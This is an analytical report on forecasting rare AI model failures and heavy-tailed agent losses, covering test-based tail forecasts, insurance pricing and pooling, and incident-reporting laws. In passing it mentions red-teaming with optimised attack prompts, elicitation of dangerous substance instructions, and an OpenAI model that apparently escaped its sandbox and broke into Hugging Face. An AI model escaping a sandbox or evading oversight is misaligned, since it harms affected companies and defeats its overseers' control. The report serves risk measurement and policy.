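Developers can test a model for failures before releasing it, rather than wait for incidents. But a test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that only one prompt in 100,000 triggers, and a widely used model may receive billions of prompts.

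Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A prompt that nearly always gets a safe reply may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
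3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

If the points lie on a line, the logarithm of p shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. For example, suppose 1 test prompt in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. Extending the line gives 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 1 prompt in 10,000, then 1.7% for 1 in 100,000 and 6.5% for 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but it describes how the riskiest prompt's p changes with the number of prompts and is unrelated to the α of incident sizes.

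They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The method did better than a lognormal fitted to all the scores, whose forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

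*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why such forecasts fail. Relying on a few high scores adds noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had only about a 13% chance of containing one, so the line usually described ordinary prompts and did not account for the attacks.

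They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. Each prompt's score was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

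Those test sets had only 44 prompts, but larger ones don't reliably fix the problem. Another check used one small model, a similar score and deployments ten times the size of the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so a developer cannot correct for the error by adding a fixed safety margin.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

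Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a risk score.

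This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. The typical error therefore fell by factors of about 8 and 4. Training the model simply to reduce risk did about equally well in the maze but much worse in the password experiment, where it cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

The method is promising, but it is too early to rely on it. In the first runs on toxic user prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

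### What test scores leave out

Even an accurate forecast of this kind gives only the chance of a bad output, so an analyst still needs a separate severity distribution for the damage it would do. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the upper end of that distribution by red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its worst failures. Testers can find, for example, the most sensitive data they can get a particular deployment to leak.

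Most of these tests also score one reply from one model, so they leave out exchanges between agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in. Tests can be too easy as well. In ERRORQUAKE, models' errors on easy questions did not reliably predict their errors on hard ones.

Other methods estimate the probability of rare failures without extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correcting for the difference. This method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful reply. But it estimates the risk for a given prompt, so it doesn't help with prompts that nobody thought to test.

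### When conditions change

Forecasting from past incidents means assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is unlikely for AI agents. The incident rate will probably rise with use. In the index by Trout and colleagues described earlier, AI incidents rose about 3.8-fold in two years, nearly doubling each year. If the insurer's 40 incidents a year doubled annually, there would be 1,240 incidents in five years instead of 200. Each doubling of the rate also multiplies the median largest loss of the year by 2.4 if α is 0.8 and by 1.6 if α is 1.5.

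Greater autonomy may also lower α if it increases the largest losses most. A drop from 1.5 to 1.2 makes a $1 billion loss about eight times as likely, the same effect as doubling the rate three times. Better monitoring could raise α.

Old records become misleading when α changes. Suppose α was 1.5 for four years, with 40 incidents a year, and fell to 1.2 in the fifth. Pooling all 200 incidents gives an estimate of about 1.43, which makes the forecast for losses above $1 billion nearly five times too low. Using only the latest 40 incidents avoids this bias, but the 95% range for α is then about 0.8 to 1.6, and the forecast is uncertain by a factor of nearly 200. An analyst can report both estimates, but no method can make up for the lack of incidents since α changed.

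In the terrorism records, the number of deadly attacks rose 20-fold while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. This suggests that the rate can change much faster than the tail, which is some reason to update the rate every year and α more cautiously, although the share above a low threshold is only a rough guide to α. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes a rate-and-severity model for catastrophes from advanced AI, assumes a constant rate, so its forecasts would be too low if use keeps growing and incidents grow with it.

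Forecasts from tests have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers change their prompts in response to a model's defences. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that even a tiny shift in the distribution can matter. If two prompts in every billion are of a new and very dangerous kind, the distribution barely changes, but the worst prompt in a billion will probably be one of them.

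### The tail that forecasters expect

Expert panels and prediction sites offer forecasts that don't depend on incident records. When forecasters give probabilities for events of two sizes, we can calculate the α that would connect them:

α = ln(N₁/N₂) / ln(x₂/x₁)

x₁ and x₂ are the two sizes, and N₁ and N₂ are the expected numbers of events at least as large as x₁ and x₂, respectively. If the probability of at least one event is P, then N = −ln(1 − P).

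*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, reports a pair of such forecasts from the site Metaculus. Another pair comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. Its experts gave separate forecasts of a global catastrophe for slow and rapid AI progress:

| Forecasters | Smaller event | Larger event | Implied α |
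|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, before 2032 | 80%: 100 deaths or $1 billion | 25%: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 0.75 for deaths, 0.32 for dollars |
| Experts, by 2050, slow progress | 62%: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 1%: death of 10% of humanity | 0.28 for deaths |
| Experts, by 2050, rapid progress | 62%: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 5%: death of 10% of humanity | 0.18 for deaths |

Except for the 0.75, these values are lower than almost every estimate for blackouts or cyber incidents. With α = 0.3, an event ten times as large is still half as likely.

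Using such a value for ordinary agent incidents would be a mistake. Forecasters probably expect the largest catastrophes to have different causes from smaller ones, so the two probabilities need not lie on the same curve. The experts' 62% was also a single forecast that did not depend on the speed of progress. The definitions are awkward too, because an event can qualify through either deaths or financial losses, and the Metaculus questions exclude disasters due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor an AI system. That exclusion could rule out many agent incidents.

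Forecasts from different groups are also hard to reconcile. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 of an event causing as few as 50 deaths or the same $100 billion in losses, from any AI-related cause. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

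Prediction markets are even less reliable when few people trade. The LessWrong post describes a set of markets on Manifold that put the chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of it killing at least 1,000 at 55%. These can't both be right, because any outcome with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000.

The institute's survey is more useful for judging how conditions might change the tail. The experts put the probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, a factor of about 12. Their forecast of reported US cybercrime losses in 2031 rose by only about half, from $46 billion under slow progress to $70 billion under rapid progress. If faster progress increased incidents of every size equally, both forecasts should have risen by about the same factor. The experts therefore seem to expect rapid progress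 to increase the most extreme harms much more than everyday ones, though fraud and global catastrophe are too different for this to be a direct estimate of how α would change.

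## Pricing insurance when losses may be heavy-tailed

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insurability: the insurer can estimate the expected loss, claims are mostly independent of each other, the insurer can bear the largest possible loss, losses happen by chance, nobody causes them on purpose, and both sides can accept the premium.

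A heavy tail makes the expected loss hard to estimate, and the largest losses may be difficult for an insurer to cover. It also raises the premium, because the insurer has to hold more capital in case of a very large claim. But claims can still be independent, and the insurer doesn't have to cover the whole loss.

### What a policy limit does

A policy limit, L, is the most an insurer will pay for one incident. It makes the expected payment finite even when the mean loss is infinite. The expected payment is the area under the exceedance curve up to L, which for a power law is

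x_min × [1 + ((L/x_min)^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α)]

When α is exactly 1, the fraction becomes ln(L/x_min). This table gives the expected payment per incident, in multiples of x_min:

| Policy limit | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × x_min | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 × x_min | 8.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 × x_min | 15.9 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| No limit | infinite | infinite | 6.0 | 3.0 |

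Raising the policy limit from 100 to 1,000 times the threshold barely increases the insurer's expected payment if α is 1.5, but nearly doubles it if α is 0.8.

A low limit also makes the price less sensitive to errors in α. Across the range of α in the earlier forecasting example, 0.8 to 1.2, the expected payment varies by a factor of 1.4 with the lowest limit in the table and 3.4 with the highest. The forecast number of losses above $1 billion varies by a factor of 16 over the same range. An insurer can therefore price a low-limit policy reasonably with far less data than it would need to forecast a catastrophe.

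The policyholder or the people harmed bear any part of a loss above the policy limit. Suppose losses start at $1 million, the limit is $50 million, and we count any loss above $10 billion as $10 billion. The policy then covers 91% of the expected damage if α is 1.5, but only 25% if α is 0.8.

A limit per incident also requires a definition of an incident. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. If a model flaw causes ten deletions at one company, each costing $20 million, a policy with a limit of $50 million per event pays $50 million if they count as one event and $200 million if they count as ten. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify what makes losses part of the same event, such as a shared faulty dataset.

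### Why pooling can fail

Insurance normally works because many customers share their losses. Suppose n companies agree to split every loss equally. A single loss then costs each member more than x only if it exceeds n times x. Under a power law, such losses are n^α times rarer than losses above x, but the pool has n times as many losses as a single company. Pooling therefore multiplies each member's chance of a very large bill by about n^(1−α). With 100 companies, pooling cuts this chance to about a tenth if α is 1.5, but raises it to about 2.5 times its original level if α is 0.8.

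This shortcut works only for bills far out in the tail. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved the stronger result that, when α is 1 or below, sharing independent losses from the same power law raises each party's chance of owing more than any given amount above the minimum loss. Suppose α is 1, the minimum loss is $1 million, and two companies can each pay up to $10 million. Alone, each has a 10% chance of a loss it can't pay. If they split both losses equally, each company's chance of owing more than $10 million rises to 11.5%.

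Sharing losses leaves each member's average loss unchanged. If that average is finite, sharing cannot raise the chance of exceeding every amount, because the average would then rise too.

An α below 1 is not unusual for large losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collected published estimates, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For banks' operational losses, the estimates were below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly so in only two. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found that combining cyber risks in one portfolio did not reduce the capital needed to cover all but the worst outcomes.

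Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, even though the amount of money in the world limits real losses. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that results can vary with the bound an analyst chooses.

Ibragimov and Walden (2007) show in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that pooling can still increase risk when losses are bounded, if the bound is large compared with the number of members. With enough members, pooling helps. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) also extended the earlier result to bounded losses in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*.

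Sharing losses can raise or lower a company's risk of ruin, depending on how many companies share. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of losing $100 million and can afford to pay $10 million. On its own, a company has a 1% chance of ruin each year. If five companies share their losses, a single loss costs each of them $20 million and ruins them all, and the chance of at least one loss in a year is 4.9%. If 20 companies share, it takes three losses in a year to ruin them, which has only a 0.1% chance of happening.

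In such a market, insurers may fail to pool their risks even though a large pool would make each of them safer, because a small pool would leave them worse off and none wants to go first. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) call this a "nondiversification trap" in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to share the risk through reinsurance (insurance for insurers), even though the market as a whole has enough capital. They suggest that a central agency could coordinate the insurers.

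A policy limit puts a low cap on what an insurer can lose on one policy. Trout and colleagues warn that diversification fails when a single loss can dwarf the rest of an insurer's policies. This danger is real for an insurer with a few policies that each cover up to $1 billion, but much smaller for one with thousands of policies that each cover up to $1 million, as long as the claims are independent.

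### When many customers claim at once

Claims are not independent if one cause can affect many customers. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it can occur even when every individual loss is small. Xu and colleagues model it by supposing that a shared failure happens with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average payment approaches

q(1 − q) × (m_shared − m_ordinary)²

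where m_shared and m_ordinary are the average payments per policy with and without a shared failure. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more of them can't reduce this part of the risk.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies and each year has a 1% chance of a shared failure. The insurer pays an average of $1,000 per policy in an ordinary year and $100,000 per policy in a year with a shared failure. Its expected payout is about $20 million a year, but a year with a shared failure would cost it $1 billion. A limit of $1 million per policy would do little to reduce that loss, because few of the claims would reach it.

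A heavy tail can also occur without accumulation. If agents at different companies make unrelated mistakes, and the damage depends on the size of each company's database, losses may have a very low α and still be independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, drew the same distinction when he said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer, but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many customers together.

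The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of accumulation, since one faulty update caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses. A flaw at one of the few large model providers could cause a similar outage among AI agents. Accumulation can also happen without a technical failure. A court ruling that makes companies liable for a common type of agent error could raise claims on thousands of policies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

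### What insurers cover in 2026

Most cover for AI agents is still "silent": it comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. The insurers collected no specific premium for this risk, and many didn't know how large it was. Customers also can't be sure what their policies cover. Leung and colleagues point out that a fake video of an executive could lead to a claim under either a crime policy or a cyber policy.

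Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. In January 2026, new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts forms for US insurers, let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues object that this definition treats a chatbot that only answers questions the same as an agent that acts on its own.

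A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI risks. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit, and others sell it separately. By July 2026, limits on separate policies had reached $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times as high.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise. Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines over time, a risk it has insured since 2018, while Armilla focuses on invented answers and broader AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product's public description named it, so their results reflect what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay. They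 call this an upper bound on the cover available.

Leung and colleagues identify the concentration of model providers as the only new problem for insurers. Some policies address it by excluding large-scale outages at a provider. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, also exclude other losses from provider failures, including defects and invented answers. Such exclusions remove much of the accumulation risk, but they can be hard to apply because, without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a provider's model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

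### Setting a price without past claims

Because insurers have no claims history for agents, Xu and colleagues propose estimating losses from what agents do. They price each job separately, using the customer, the task and the agent's trace, which is a log of its actions. Their formula for the expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. The estimate of p comes from scoring each action on features such as how many systems it can affect. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

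On simulated customers, this method's average pricing error was $569, compared with about $17,700 for charging everyone who used the same product the same price. This improvement is weak evidence about real claims, because the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses. In a test on 5,000 real coding traces, a version of the score predicted failures only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.637.

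The traces may be more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 coding traces, using the score to decide when to review or isolate an agent's actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method can improve on a flat price given enough data, but the proof assumes a maximum payment, so it doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed losses. If nothing else changes, the amount of data that guarantees an improvement grows with the fourth power of that maximum, so a maximum ten times as high could require 10,000 times as many jobs.

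Another approach is to adapt the distribution of a similar risk. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with the known distribution for the old machines and adds a small chance, ε, of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and the analyst updates both as data arrive.

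This approach estimates extreme losses, but the result depends heavily on the experts' choices. Suppose 1% of failures come from a power law that starts at $1 million, and the policy limit is $1 billion. These failures add $159,000 to the expected payment per failure if α is 0.8, and $29,000 if α is 1.5. An insurer that uses this approach should therefore calculate the premium for several values of α.

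### A plan for larger policies

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer policies covering billions of dollars per company by 2030 if they cooperate. Their plan has eight parts, including shared incident data, models of accumulation risk, safety standards, clearer contracts and continuous monitoring. An insurer would base the price on tests of the customer's agents, adjust it for the customer's safeguards and industry, and add a charge for accumulation risk.

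The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would benefit from a larger market, and several co-authors work for other insurers or brokers. These ties are a reason for caution about claims such as the company's estimate that about $200 billion of US economic output over a decade depends on what insurers do. The company got this figure by assuming that insurance would change the US score on an AI readiness index, then scaling an International Monetary Fund forecast in proportion.

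The cost of much higher limits depends on α. If losses start at $1 million, raising a limit from $50 million to $1 billion increases the expected payment from $2.7 million to $2.9 million at α = 1.5, but from $6.9 million to $15.9 million at α = 0.8. The insurer also needs enough capital to pay a claim 20 times as large, so the premium would rise even at α = 1.5.

Even with this plan in place, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes costing more than $50 billion. They call these societal-scale risks, and their examples include AI-enabled bioterrorism and losing control of an AI system. They compare them with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost about $20 trillion. They expect private markets to offer limited cover for smaller events, such as the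 CrowdStrike outage.

The line is a rough judgement of how much the market can pay. Elsewhere in the report, Trout and colleagues put the limit of private capacity in the low tens of billions. The cyber catastrophe that Henderson and colleagues extrapolated, at $100 billion to $250 billion, would be well above both figures.

### Who could cover the rest

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They base the idea on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which US nuclear operators insure each other. A mutual can inspect its members, make them follow safety rules and fund research that no single company would pay for.

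A mutual of AI developers would be much less effective at spreading risk, because it would have few members and one flaw or court ruling could affect them all. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that companies whose losses have infinite means can't reduce their risk by sharing those losses among themselves, and may need to transfer them to outsiders. The best argument for a mutual is therefore that it could prevent catastrophes, since it could pay for them only up to a fixed amount its members can afford.

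Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, who put up money in advance and receive high interest. If a specified catastrophe happens, some or all of their money goes to pay the claims. Investors can't lose more than they put in, and they needn't have any other exposure to AI accidents.

However, such bonds are expensive because the full amount has to be set aside from the start. They make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors also need to know how likely they are to lose their money, so someone still has to estimate the tail. Trout and colleagues add that AI developers know much more about the risk than investors do.

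Trout and colleagues propose a government backstop for the largest losses. The United States already has one for nuclear accidents under the Price–Anderson Act. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. Each private layer has a fixed maximum, so insurers don't have to estimate the mean of the whole distribution.

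The US government created another backstop after September 2001, when insurers began to exclude terrorism. Some airlines and builders could no longer get the insurance their lenders required, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. The backstop brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged companies to take more risk. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could require premiums, security measures and disclosure in return for covering the largest losses.

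## Recording incidents so that the tail can be estimated

Researchers could fit tails to blackout sizes because US utilities must report every disturbance above a fixed size. No comparable rule covers AI agents. Until someone systematically records the sizes of agent incidents, insurers and governments will have to guess the tail exponent α when they set high policy limits or plan a backstop.

### How US utilities report blackouts

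The federal reporting form, long known as OE-417, dates from the late 1970s. Under the current version, the Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, a utility has one hour to report an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts (MW) or more that lasts at least 15 minutes. It has six hours to report that more than 50,000 customers have lost power for an hour or more. The utility first estimates the megawatts lost and customers affected, then sends final figures within 72 hours. Utilities that fail to report can be fined.

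The records still have large gaps. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) started with 933 reports from 1984 to 2006 and merged those about the same event (the August 2003 blackout had six). Of the 856 remaining events, 207 had no recorded size, and there were no records for March to November 1998. The researchers dropped events below both the 300 MW and 50,000-customer thresholds, because utilities could largely choose whether to report them. They could tell from these legal thresholds which part of the records was likely to be nearly complete.

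A change in reporting rules can be mistaken for a change in the grid's reliability. Fisher, Eto and LaCommare (2013), in *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability*, describe how the government extended the duty to report to municipal utilities and cooperatives in the 1990s, which raised the number of organisations that had to file from around 50 to around 200. Reports to the department jumped again in 2007, when the grid's reliability organisation, NERC, made reporting to it mandatory. In several papers, researchers had treated a rise in NERC's counts as a rise in blackouts without checking whether the records were complete.

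Fisher and colleagues also compared the department's list with NERC's. In 2009, 22 events were on both lists, 3 were only on NERC's and 9 only on the department's. If the lists were independent, we would expect about one event to be missing from both (3 × 9 / 22). The true number could be higher, because utilities can send the same form to both organisations, so an event that a utility forgets to report will be missing from both lists.

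Errors in hurried size estimates bias α less than missing events do. When NERC later investigated a few events in detail, it changed the number of customers affected by at most 22%. If such percentage errors are unrelated to blackout size, the slope of the tail stays about the same. Fisher and colleagues still recommended a second, "archival" report, due weeks after the event instead of hours. Chinthavali and Tansakul (2024) repeated the recommendation in *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417*, noting that some records still had blank sizes or even negative durations.

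### How missing incidents change α

No AI incident catalogue is known to include every incident above a given size. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database relies mainly on news and trade media. The database's editors began recording responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. An incident's chance of entering the database therefore depends on how severe it is, whether it makes a good story and whether anyone outside the company finds out.

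An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 incidents cost more than $100,000 each, and their costs follow a power law with α = 1. Then 900 cost less than $1 million, 90 cost between $1 million and $10 million, and 10 cost more than that. The press might miss 9 in 10 of the incidents below $1 million, and companies might settle the ten largest in secret. The estimated α would be:

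| Incidents missing from the records | Fitted above $100,000 | Fitted above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 in 10 of those below $1 million | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| All ten above $10 million | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| Both | 0.53 | 1.34 |

Raising the threshold completely fixes the error from missing small incidents, but worsens the error from large ones that are kept secret. With an α of 1.34, the forecast number of losses above $1 billion is too low by a factor of about 12. A reporting system can therefore ignore small incidents, but it must capture nearly all large ones.

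### What to record

A database designed for estimating the tail needs these fields:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Size in dollars, people or records, with a low and a high estimate | Severity grades cannot give α, and the true size is often uncertain |
| The rule for what counts as one incident | Merging or splitting incidents can change α |
| The size above which companies must report, and the date of any change | Analysts need to know where the records should be complete |
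| How much companies use agents, such as the number of actions per month | More incidents may only reflect more use |
| Links between incidents with the same cause | One flaw should not count as many independent incidents |
| The order in which failures spread | Analysts can estimate the branching ratio, λ |
| What the agent could access | Analysts can test whether large losses come from large targets |
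| The date and amount of each revision to the loss | Analysts can compare incidents at the same age |
| Near misses, in a separate list | They reveal weaknesses but have no loss to fit |

When an incident happens, companies need to record facts such as the agent's tool access and whether safeguards worked, because news reports rarely include them. Kumar and colleagues could not establish tool access for any of their 487 records, and for 390 of them they could not tell from the sources whether safeguards had worked.

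Measuring use also helps analysts compare incidents from different years. Hines and colleagues scaled blackouts to electricity demand, so a 300 MW blackout in 1984 counted as 498 MW at the year 2000's level of demand. Losses from agents may need a similar adjustment as companies trust them with more money.

Near misses should be listed separately from incidents that caused harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, mixes the two, and Paeth and colleagues cite its record of self-driving Uber cars running red lights. A near miss has a loss of zero, which has no logarithm, so it can't be included in the fit. It can still help in estimating λ, because an error that someone stopped after two steps is a short cascade. Leaving out such cases would make errors appear to spread further than they usually do.

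### What to publish each year

The database's operator should publish the number of incidents above the threshold, n, and their average log size:

average log size = (1/n) Σ log₁₀(x_i / x_min)

This is the same kind of index as the one for blackouts described earlier. For a power law, α is 0.434 divided by the average log size.

Suppose 40 incidents exceed $1 million in one year, with an average log size of 0.43, and 60 do the next year, with an average of 0.50. The estimates of α are 1.01 and 0.87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone can pool the two years by weighting each average by its number of incidents, which gives a combined average of 0.472 and an α of 0.92.

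The ordinary mean would be a poor substitute because one huge loss can dominate it, as with blackouts. The operator should also publish how many incidents exceed $10 million and how many exceed $100 million, because the average alone cannot show whether the tail departs from a power law.

### What current laws collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods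 (2025). They must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, but the requirements listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) do not include the incident's size.

The threshold is also far too high for studying the tail. For property damage, a catastrophic risk means more than $1 billion in damage. In the earlier forecasting example, 40 incidents a year exceed $1 million. If α is 1, only about one incident every 25 years would exceed $1 billion.

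According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that even the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI agrees that three of the four categories did not apply, but finds the fourth, on deception, less clear.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law also include incident reporting. Another article from the institute, *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, concludes that the break-in would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states.

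Under a broader duty in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report "serious incidents" to national regulators. The Act defines these by the kind of harm, such as a death or serious harm to property, and sets no dollar threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) described the duty as adopted but not yet implemented. Makers of the riskiest general-purpose models also agree to report serious incidents if they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. Their reports describe the harm and who suffered it, but in no fixed unit.

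California may soon change its rules. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI called on the state to expand SB 53 after the summer's incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, LAist, 2026), and the state released its next steps in November. Adding a dollar range to each report and lowering the threshold to about $1 million would make the records far more useful for estimating α.

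The state would also need reports from companies that use agents. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer usually knows the loss better than the developer does.

### Objections to reporting

Short reports take little time to complete, so they should not cost companies much. The Department of Energy estimates that its form takes 1.8 hours. Even if an AI report took ten times as long, 40 reports a year would take only 720 hours across the whole industry. Calculating an exact loss could take much longer, which is another reason to accept a range.

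Confidentiality is a stronger objection, since a report may reveal trade secrets or a weakness that others could exploit. California exempts SB 53 reports from public-records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year. The number of incidents and the average logarithm of their sizes would fit that rule, provided there are enough incidents to hide each company's loss.

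The grid form is a more open model. Utilities can ask the government to withhold their name, address and description of the event if these meet the legal exemptions, but the form's exemptions do not cover the size fields. The department also publishes yearly tables of events going back to 2000.

Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that reports a $50 million loss may give plaintiffs and regulators evidence against it. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems combine learning from incidents with holding companies responsible, since the prospect of a fine discourages reporting. They suggest that the two purposes may need separate systems. A legislature could also bar size reports from being used in court but let plaintiffs find the same facts elsewhere.

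Companies may not comply with a legal duty to report. Staff at the Department of Energy told Fisher and colleagues that they had limited resources for enforcement and did not know how many events went unreported. Hines and colleagues were less worried about the largest blackouts, because a utility can hardly hide such a public event. A company could much more easily hide a large loss from an agent's bad trade, so regulators would need audits or a second source of data.

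### Mandatory, voluntary and insurance records

Of the three approaches, only mandatory reporting can require every company to report incidents above a set threshold, so it is the best basis for estimating α. It works poorly for near misses, which are numerous, hard to define and easy to hide.

Voluntary reporting suits near misses better, especially if employees can report without fear of punishment. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, according to Wei and Heim. But voluntary reports are a poor basis for statistics. NASA warns users of its voluntary aviation reporting system not to estimate the total frequency of incidents or stable trends from its reports, as Kumar and colleagues note.

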